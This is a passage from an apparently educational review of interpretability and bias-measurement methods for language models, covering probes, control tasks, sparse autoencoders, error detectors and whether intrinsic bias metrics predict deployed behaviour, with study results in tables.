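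Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this last problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older contextual model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge can't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

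| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the second could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

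Control tasks don't suit every kind of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the representations.

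Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same step. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The hospital could similarly shuffle labels among sentences of the same length.

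A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with a simple probe, and checking carefully when only a complex one succeeds.

### Removing or swapping what the probe found

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the property. If a model relies on parts of speech to predict the next word, then erasing them from its vectors should make its predictions worse. For the probe's direction w, the formula is much like the one for removing a dominant direction:

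new h = h − [(h·w) / (w·w)] w

For the confirmed diagnosis in the earlier example, h·w is 1 and w·w is 6.25, so the new vector is (2, 1) − 0.16 × (1.5, −2) = (1.76, 1.32). Its product with w is zero, so the probe gives a probability of 0.5. The ruled-out diagnosis becomes (1.6, 1.2), which also gives 0.5. The engineer then runs the model's remaining layers on the altered vectors. If the model starts assigning codes for diagnoses that the notes rule out, it probably used that direction when assigning codes.

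If the output doesn't change, the model may still be using the property, because other directions or other parts of the network may carry copies of it. Researchers therefore often train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat the removal until no linear probe succeeds. Repeated removal can damage unrelated information, which may itself make the output worse.

Activation patching swaps the property between two texts instead of deleting it. The engineer could remove the ruled-out diagnosis's component along w and add the confirmed diagnosis's component, 0.16w, in its place. The probe outputs 0.73 for the resulting vector, (1.84, 0.88), as it did for the confirmed diagnosis. If the model now assigns the code, the swapped component contains information that the model uses. The result can depend on the layer and token at which the engineer makes the swap.

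Both tests require stopping the model partway through and changing its numbers, so outsiders can't run them on Google's or Meta's systems. They are also unnecessary for some purposes. A probe that reliably flags wrong codes is useful to a hospital even if the coding model never uses the information the probe picks up.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for candidate properties without labels. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

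h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is how strongly that feature is active. The number of features, m, is usually several times the length of the vector, but most of the z values are zero for any one token. In the standard version, training minimises:

squared distance between h and the rebuilt vector + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. Other versions instead limit the number of active features directly, for example to 32 per token.

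The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict if the feature will be active in new passages. If the predictions are poor, the feature may have no clear meaning, or the description may just be bad.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In their test, a person sees five short passages, four in which a feature is active and one in which it isn't, and has to pick out the one where it isn't. They took the test themselves on 56 features from a language model with 135 million weights. Their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% when the active passages came from the tenth with the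 strongest activation. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a model can probably do most of this checking. The test shows that people can see a pattern in the passages, but not that the language model uses the feature.

Features can be unreliable in other ways. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A moderation team that relied on a general "insult" feature could miss particular insults for the same reason. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features almost never activate.

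Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features make better inputs for a probe than the original activations do. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task they chose the best method on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus autoencoder probes. They chose an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered the average test score. It gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one label was rare. When some labels were deliberately wrong, plain logistic regression did better than autoencoder probes. An ordinary probe is therefore the better choice if a hospital can already name and label the property it cares about, though autoencoders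 might still help find properties nobody thought to label.

### Disguised hate speech

Moderators could use a probe as a classifier that runs on a generative model's activations. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with fine-tuned encoders and direct prompting. They tested the methods on three versions of Chinese hate speech: the original posts, copies with some words replaced by emoji, and copies with some words replaced by homophones. They also tested whether each method could recognise false statements in English. The table gives F1 scores, and the encoder score in each column is the best of four.

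| Method | Original posts | Emoji | Sound-alikes | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.894 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.758 |
| Non-linear classifier on activations | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.764 | 0.900 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.766 | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.861 |
| Prompting the same generative model | 0.659 | 0.615 | 0.593 | 0.862 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.754 | 0.741 | – |

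The encoders, with about 100 million weights each, beat every method based on a 7-billion-weight generative model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitutions follow regular patterns, which an encoder can learn because it processes the words on both sides, and that generative models' training data contained little of this coded language. The result is reversed for false statements because recognising them takes knowledge of the world, which larger models have more of.

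Some of the gap between the second and fourth rows probably arises because the classifier learned from labelled posts how the annotators applied their definition, while the prompted model received no examples. The generative model's activations may also contain information about hate speech that doesn't appear in its answers. The encoders had a further advantage because fine-tuning adapted their vectors to the task, while the generative model's vectors stayed fixed. The results are therefore a good guide to which method to try, but they don't show which model had better representations before fine-tuning, and the generative models are old by now.

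### Harmful statements and their opposites

Moderation systems have often failed to distinguish a hateful statement from its negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether models' vectors reflect this difference. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differed only by a negation. In the other, some pairs used different wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

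Their probe learns without labels. The researchers add "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, and the probe gives each copy a score p between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's internal estimate of truth. Training minimises:

(p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No))²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Each pair of statements then has four scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the safe statement's scores with "Yes" and "No", and p₃ and p₄ are the harmful statement's, the two measures are:

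contradiction index = p₁p₃ + p₂p₄

polar consistency = ±½[(p₁ − p₄)² + (p₂ − p₃)²]

The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is near zero if accepting one statement scores about the same as rejecting the other. It takes a minus sign if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. Sadiekh and colleagues give these invented examples:

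| Pattern | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows have almost the same results, although they favour opposite sides. The two measures assess consistency, so an auditor would also need labels to tell which side the probe favours. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the scores separate safe statements from harmful ones.

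The researchers tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion weights. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion weights, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed the average contradiction index in the larger models by 0.32, while the change between the two kinds of statement pair was only 0.07. The probe's scores therefore depended on the negation itself and not just on an extra word. The probe couldn't identify harmful statements from "not" alone, because the word appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones.

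The separation was still far from clean. Even in layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The study also didn't alter the activations, so a model may represent the negation in some layer without using it to decide whether to remove a post.

### Which group a text is about

A moderation team might also want a probe that identifies the group a post mentions, to compare error rates across groups without labelling every post by hand. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested such probes with eight datasets and models from 11 families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over every cut-off and has a maximum of 1.

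Linear probes were almost perfect on WinoQueer, a set of handwritten stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, and on a set of biographies whose pronouns revealed the person's gender. On three collections of real posts used in hate-speech research, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 on the first, 0.08 to 0.31 on the second and 0.11 to 0.23 on the third. A team that tested the method only on handwritten sentences would have greatly overestimated how well it works on real posts.

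The low scores may come from the labels rather than the representations. In two of the three collections, annotators had marked only the groups that a post attacked, so the probe had to tell targets from groups merely mentioned. The annotators also disagreed with each other. But in a dataset of tweets labelled for African American English, probes on OpenAI's embeddings did no better than guessing, while probes on some other models scored above 0.9. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models lose information about dialect by the last layer. If so, an auditor who used only those embeddings could not find out whether a moderation system treats the dialect unfairly.

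### Detecting wrong answers

The same method can predict whether a model's answer is wrong. In the usual design, which *LLM Microscope* (2025) follows, researchers mark many of the model's answers as right or wrong. A classifier then learns to predict these marks from the question, the model's answer and the activations, without access to the correct answer.

In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested a linear probe on 4,000 variants of 500 exam questions, with both right and wrong answers. Some variants were worded like a patient's question, a clinical note or casual speech. The probe's AUROC was 6 to 11 points (out of 100) higher than that of two common checks, which measure how uncertain the model's word choices are and how often it repeats an answer when asked again. But the probe only matched a third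 check, in which the model is asked whether the answer is correct and the probability of "yes" is the score. A hospital that can see token probabilities could therefore get much the same warning of wrong answers without reading the model's internal activity.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a model's activations help detect errors beyond what is visible from outside. They built a strong detector from the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then added a probe's score to see how much the detector changed. Their questions were about cybersecurity, but one task closely resembles medical coding. The model reads a description of a security weakness or an attack technique and must give its official identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it includes an identifier that doesn't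 exist.

On this task the probe raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. The identifier alone gave Qwen's detector an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the same invented identifiers kept recurring, so there was little room to improve. In practice, a program could look the identifier up, as it could with a billing code.

On multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 once the outside detector could also use the full text of the response. A gain of 0.039 means that, given 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the detector would rank the right answer above the wrong one in about four more pairs. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to hospitals, because most errors in the best coding systems are real codes that don't belong on the patient's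 list. The probe may also save money even where it adds little accuracy, since asking for repeated answers means running the model several times.

For medical coding, getting accurate labels is the harder problem. Hospital coders' lists are incomplete, so a probe trained on them would learn to flag some correct codes as errors.

For search, *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a linear probe that looks for answers the retrieved text doesn't support. A separate "observer" model reads the passage, the question and the answer, and the probe uses the average of the observer's vectors over the answer's tokens. It leaves out the passage's vectors because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question share the same passage. Once the observer has run, the probe takes less than half a millisecond.

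The observer can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, so outsiders could use this method on Google's AI Overviews. The score would give no information about the representations inside Google's model, though, and a single average for the whole answer wouldn't show which sentence lacks support.

Some probes make their prediction before the model writes anything. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) use only the activations from the question. A hospital could use such a probe to send difficult charts straight to a human coder. These predictions seem to be harder when the model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that non-linear probes had little or no advantage over linear ones when models answered in the standard way. But when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the non-linear probe's was 0.76.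 The paper suggests that reasoning leaves the information in a form that a linear probe can't fully extract. Many current models reason before they answer, so results from older models may overstate how well linear probes work now.

### Texts unlike the training examples

A probe will often be applied to texts that differ from its training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight of their tasks by changing the language, altering the spelling of names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built on autoencoder features often did worse than plain logistic regression on the changed texts. One such probe, which detected the phrase "living room", was tested in a different language. Its eight features included one that responded to living rooms and one that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model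 rated most relevant raised AUROC by 0.024, so some of the others probably reflected coincidences in the training data.

More complex probes don't reliably solve the problem. Schröder and colleagues trained linear and non-linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The non-linear probes did better than the linear ones when trained on Jigsaw, which had at least ten times as many examples as the other two hate-speech datasets. They did worse when trained on one of the smaller datasets, probably because they had learned how its annotators assigned labels.

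Error detectors may be especially vulnerable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. If that is right, a probe for wrong answers could fail on a true statement in an unfamiliar format, such as a hospital's new note template. The hospital would need new labelled examples to check whether the probe still worked. It would also need to retrain the probe whenever the vendor changed the model, because a probe's weights apply only to the vectors of one layer in one version.

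## Whether internal measures predict how a deployed model behaves

A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict the behaviour it is meant to warn about. A probe trained on one model's errors can do this for that model, at least on similar texts. The 2022 complaint called for a more general test of a model's representations, one that would be informative whatever people later built on them. Researchers have mostly looked for a link between internal measures and behaviour in social bias, where they can score both the vectors and the output. Their results conflict, largely because of what happens to the model between the two measurements.

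### Biased vectors and biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained static vectors with word2vec and fastText and made many versions, some more biased and some less. They either removed up to 5% of the training text, such as sentences that pair women with housekeeping, or moved the finished vectors of chosen words closer together or farther apart. They scored each version with the association test described earlier (WEAT), trained an application on it while keeping the vectors fixed, and measured how much the application's precision or recall differed between groups.

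One application detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and the other identified whom English pronouns refer to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased system may choose the nurse.

Across hundreds of trained systems, no relationship between the association score and a system's bias held in every setting. For pronouns, the score had a moderate positive correlation with the bias of systems built on word2vec, but none with the bias of those built on fastText. For hate speech in English, a higher score went with a larger gap in recall when the researchers had adjusted the vectors after training, but with a smaller gap when they had changed the training text, and the two trends cancelled out when combined. The Spanish results had no consistent pattern.

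The researchers advised engineers to test the application itself. They also cited 2016 work by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, who found that scores on word-similarity lists did not predict results in applications well, so the problem isn't limited to bias. The researchers expected contextual models to be no better, because extra layers would complicate the relationship between internal measures and an application's behavior.

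Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, they computed an internal score for every group, such as each religion, and took the variance across groups, which is zero if all groups score the same. They then fine-tuned the model to detect toxic comments or hate speech, and took the variance of the rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless texts about each group. If the internal score were a good guide, models with a low variance in internal scores would also have a low variance in these error rates.

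The table gives the correlations for a contextual version of the association test, which uses the usual pleasant and unpleasant words in the third column and toxic and non-toxic words in the last.

| Task test | Groups | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Toxic comments | Race | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Toxic comments | Religion | 0.28 | 0.42 |
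| Hate speech | Gender | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech | Race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hate speech | Religion | 0.23 | 0.43 |

A second internal score, based on the probability a model assigns to pleasant or unpleasant words when filling in a blank, was no more consistent. Its correlation with bias in hate-speech detection was 0.73 for race, 0.10 for gender and −0.38 for religion. A moderation team that used this score to choose a model would have done well on race and badly on religion, and it couldn't have known this in advance.

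### Mismatched words, noisy tests and small samples

The results may be weak partly because the usual association test measures pleasantness, while the task is about toxicity. All six correlations rose when Cao and colleagues matched the test's words to the task, but most were still low. With 19 models, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant by the usual standard, and only one in the table does.

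*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, taking the words for the association test from the task tests. This made the correlations between the association and task scores moderate to high for pronouns, but they stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the association score was zero, the pronoun system had an F1 gap of about 0.1, so an auditor relying on that score would have underestimated the bias.

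How well an internal measure predicts bias in an application depends on the texts used to compute it, as well as the words. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure that had correlated strongly with an application's bias explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when it was computed on a different dataset from the one in the task test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models to identify people's occupations from their biographies, and found that some internal measures tracked the resulting bias well and others did not. It attributes part of the disagreement to differences in the sentences and vectors that each measure uses. With only five models, some of the strong correlations may have been due to chance.

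Task tests are noisy too. Cao and colleagues found that some prompts about religion in one text-generation test were toxic, which affected the models' output. Removing those prompts changed one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, the share of GPT-2's sentences classified as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. No internal measure of GPT-2's weights could predict that change, because the weights stayed the same.

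### What fine-tuning changes

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa, the encoder behind the medical coding system PLM-ICD, to study the effect of fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

For the biographies, the internal score was how strongly the original model associated each occupation with "she" or "he". The finished classifier's bias was its recall for women's biographies divided by its recall for men's, with gender inferred from the pronouns in each biography. For the comments, the internal score was how negative the model's predicted words were after phrases such as "gay people are". The classifier's bias was how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned the group.

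Without any intervention, the internal scores predicted the classifiers' biases fairly well, with correlations of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across 50 terms for groups of people. The researchers then changed the original model before fine-tuning by adding random noise to its vectors, applying a published method for removing bias, or replacing all its weights with random ones. If bias passed from the original model to the classifier, the classifier's bias should have changed as well.

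Removing gender information barely changed the biography classifier's bias. However much the researchers removed, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A classifier that started from random weights had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comments, the researchers' changes had a modest effect, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

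Most of the original correlation came from a common cause. RoBERTa's training text and the fine-tuning biographies both contain more female nurses than male ones, so the original model and the classifier can acquire the same bias separately. In a statistical model that included both the original model's bias and the share of women in an occupation's biographies, a 10% rise in that share went with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. The ratio changed by only 0.5% with a reduction in the original model's bias as large as the bias-removal method had produced for nurses. An internal score can therefore predict a classifier's bias without measuring its source, and the prediction may fail when a company fine-tunes on unusual data.

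Changing the fine-tuning data didn't remove the bias either. The occupation classifier's bias stayed almost the same when the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation. When they deleted every comment that mentioned a group, the toxicity classifier still labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. A version that started from random weights did not have this problem, so the fault must have come from what RoBERTa had learned before fine-tuning. An inspection of the public model might find this kind of problem.

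These results cover one English encoder and two classification tasks, but they are relevant to moderation and medical coding, where companies fine-tune models like RoBERTa. An internal score would be most useful before fine-tuning, when a company is choosing a model, but a score measured then is also the least informative about the finished system.

### Models adapted by prompting

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so an internal measure might predict the behaviour of a prompted model better. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this at Apple with versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, such as the nurse or the farmer. They first let the model continue the text normally, then asked it a multiple-choice question about the same sentence. In both cases, they measured how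 much more often the model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate test with questions about other characteristics, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), added instructions to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. The correlation for gender never fell below 0.92.

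A high correlation shows that a model is biased about the same occupations in both settings, but not that the bias is equally large. If the scores for three occupations are −40, 0 and 40 before prompting and −10, 0 and 10 afterwards, the correlation is 1, although three-quarters of the bias has gone. Similarly, the smaller Llama model's average bias on sentences with only one right answer fell from 27.7% to 7.3% when it answered multiple-choice questions. A company would still have to measure the remaining bias to know whether it was acceptable.

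The two tests also used the same sentences and the same scoring. Sivakumar and colleagues chose this design because they blamed earlier failures partly on comparing unlike measures. This close match makes their result convincing for this task. But *Choose Your Lenses* found that a strong correlation can vanish when the sentences differ, and a company is unlikely to have an internal test that matches its task so closely.

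In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave two quite different tests to eight recent models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first, each model guessed from a Chilean surname alone how prestigious a person's university was or what type of school they had attended. In the second, it scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places or legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames.

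Seven of the eight models clearly associated upper-class surnames with high status. The gap between upper-class and common surnames ranged from 7 points out of 100 for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini. But in five models, the surname's effect on the applicant's score was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model showed a clear and sizeable advantage for upper-class names. The correlation between association and effect was 0.20, which was not significant.

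We can learn little from that correlation, because a measure can't predict differences between models that all behave in nearly the same way. Gemini's result is more informative, because the model had the strongest association and almost no bias in its decisions. A model can link a name to wealth but not use that link when it has better evidence about the applicant. The associations here came from the models' answers, not their vectors, but the same caution applies to tests of either kind.

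### RPAM and a new attempt at prediction

Hodel and colleagues developed the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) in response to the early failures. One of them, Aylin Caliskan, also co-wrote the 2022 complaint. RPAM uses a model's token probabilities, so it works only on generative models whose developers or users can read those probabilities.

To score the word "joy", a program gives the model the text "These words are associated: joy and", and reads its raw score for each of a set of attribute words as the continuation. If z(v, t) is the raw score for attribute word v after target word t, and v₁ to v_n are all the attribute words, then

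p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / [exp(z(v₁, t)) + … + exp(z(v_n, t))]

This is the softmax function from the model's last step, applied to the attribute words instead of the whole vocabulary. The valence score for a word is the average p of the pleasant attribute words minus the average p of the unpleasant ones.

Suppose the only attribute words are "love" and "filth". The model gives them probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 after "joy", and 0.0004 and 0.0001 after the rarer word "bliss". The raw difference is ten times larger for "joy", although "love" is four times as likely as "filth" in both cases. RPAM rescales each pair to sum to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 both times, so "joy" and "bliss" have the same valence score of 0.6.

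On GPT-2, this adjustment raised RPAM's correlation with human ratings of pleasantness from −0.37 to 0.79 with one template and from 0.02 to 0.85 with another. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from poor measures rather than from the lack of a link between what a model encodes and what it does.

Hodel and colleagues ran three experiments on GPT-2 and two 7-billion-weight versions of Mistral, one trained as a chatbot. In the first, RPAM detected all ten standard human-like associations in every model, such as flowers with pleasantness and male names with careers. But the experiment included no pairs of groups that should show no association, so it could not test for false alarms.

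The second experiment compared RPAM with human judgements. For single words, its scores had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.71 with ratings of pleasantness. RPAM also sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.73 (guessing would score 0.5). Hodel and colleagues report that RPAM reached 0.85 on GPT-2, higher than the 0.76 from the 2022 test, VAST. However, VAST reached 0.87 on the same model and word list when Wolfe and Caliskan removed two dominant directions from layer 8. Hodel and colleagues had also chosen their templates by how well they worked on GPT-2 with some of the same word lists, which probably raised RPAM's scores on that model. The Mistral results are better evidence because they did not tune the templates on Mistral.

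The third experiment is the most relevant, because it compared RPAM with the models' output. The chatbot rated words for pleasantness from 1 to 5. The other Mistral model classified the film reviews, as did a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on reviews from the same collection. The table shows how closely each model's output matched RPAM's scores and human judgements.

| Task | Statistic | Match with RPAM | Match with people |
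|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chatbot rates words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral classifies reviews | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 classifies reviews | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

RPAM predicted the outputs, but human ratings predicted them better on two of the three tasks and equally well on the third. Someone could have used a 1986 list of human ratings to predict how the chatbot would rate "murder", without examining the model's internals.

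An internal measure is most valuable where a model departs from human judgement, so it matters whether RPAM adds anything to the human ratings. For the chatbot, this can be estimated from three published correlations: 0.73 between RPAM and the output, 0.89 between people and the output, and 0.70 between RPAM and people. The partial correlation, which measures the link between RPAM and the output among words that people rate alike, is

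(0.73 − 0.89 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.89²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.33

RPAM therefore contains a little information about the chatbot that the human ratings lack. The human ratings explain about 79% of the variation in the ranking of the chatbot's answers, and adding RPAM raises this to about 81%.

For GPT-2, the researchers ran RPAM on the fine-tuned version, so the match of 0.92 doesn't show that a score for the public model would have predicted the finished classifier's behaviour. They also made the two classes equal in size and then set the cut-off between positive and negative reviews at the median score, a cut-off that would flag half of all posts in a moderation system.

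None of the three tasks involved ranking pages, removing posts or coding charts. All three ask for much the same thing that RPAM measures, whether a text is pleasant or positive. It remains unknown whether RPAM could predict a less similar behaviour, such as how often a moderation system wrongly removes posts about one group.

### Internal profiles and benchmark scores

In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) took three measures other than bias and valence from eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Two of them, effective rank and participation ratio, count the directions in which a model's vectors vary. The third is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. The researchers compared all three with scores on tests of knowledge,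 reasoning and instruction-following.

All nine correlations were negative, ranging from about −0.32 to −0.75, so models with more confident predictions and more compact vectors tended to score higher. Only the correlation between entropy and reasoning was significant (p = 0.03), and one significant result out of nine is weak evidence. The other eight results are not evidence against a link. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than a quarter of the time.

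Model size is a more serious problem than the number of models. Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks, and in this group they also had lower entropy, with a correlation of −0.85 between entropy and the logarithm of the number of weights. When the researchers controlled for model size, the correlation between entropy and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, weakened from −0.80 to −0.29 and was no longer significant. An open model's size is easy to look up, so an internal measure has to predict behavior better than size does. The measures of text quality discussed earlier had a similar problem with text length.

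The links were stronger on two tasks that Chakraborty and colleagues designed to suit their measures. In one, the model had to recognise an ambiguous phrase and use a hint to choose its meaning, and models with lower entropy tended to do better (correlation −0.79). In the other, the model had to continue a pattern of symbols, and models with a lower participation ratio tended to do better (also −0.79). But the ambiguity task had only 20 distinct items, each used five times, and its correlation with entropy varied between −0.44 and −0.87 depending on the length of the texts used to measure entropy.

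The researchers argue that two models with similar benchmark scores can work differently inside, and that this could matter on a new task, though they don't propose replacing benchmarks. For example, Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B do about equally well on the reasoning test, but Qwen's vectors vary in far fewer directions. Such a difference is only a warning if it makes the models behave differently, and the researchers' results with independent tests are too uncertain to establish that.

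### Changing hidden valence

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) directly changed the vectors inside seven open models to see whether a model's internal valence affects its choices. To find a direction for valence, they averaged each model's activations on short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and did the same for negative states, such as distress and dread. They then subtracted the negative average from the positive one.

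1. The model described its experience in two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". It did this six times for each.
2. The researchers ran the same text through the model again. While it processed the passages about one zone, they added the valence direction to the vectors in its middle layer. The model stored the resulting keys and values, which attention uses when it processes later tokens.
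3. They stopped adding the direction, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and compared the probabilities with those from an unaltered run.

In five of the seven models, adding positive valence made the model more likely to choose that zone, and adding negative valence made it less likely. The effect grew with the amount added, and adding random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects. The visible text was identical, so the difference must have come from the stored vectors.

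The finding's relevance to a deployed system is less clear. In ordinary use, the text and the weights determine the stored vectors, so the same text can't produce different vectors unless someone interferes with the model. The choices were also between meaningless labels, so almost nothing else could influence the answer. Abdullah X's models, by contrast, were given qualifications, and the surname mostly didn't affect their answers.

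One of Berg and Kaiser's results is evidence against using the presence of a direction to predict behaviour. They compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect on choices was nearly absent in the earliest version and emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the valence direction hardly changed between versions, so an inspector who checked only for its presence would have got the same result at every stage and missed the change in behaviour.

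### Whether task tests are enough

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise testing the application itself, which is a serious objection to the 2022 complaint. By the time a company has to approve a system, it can run the whole system on realistic examples, and the results reflect the fine-tuning, the prompt and the cut-off as well as the representations. An internal score measures only the representations, and even RPAM's correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation in the output unexplained.

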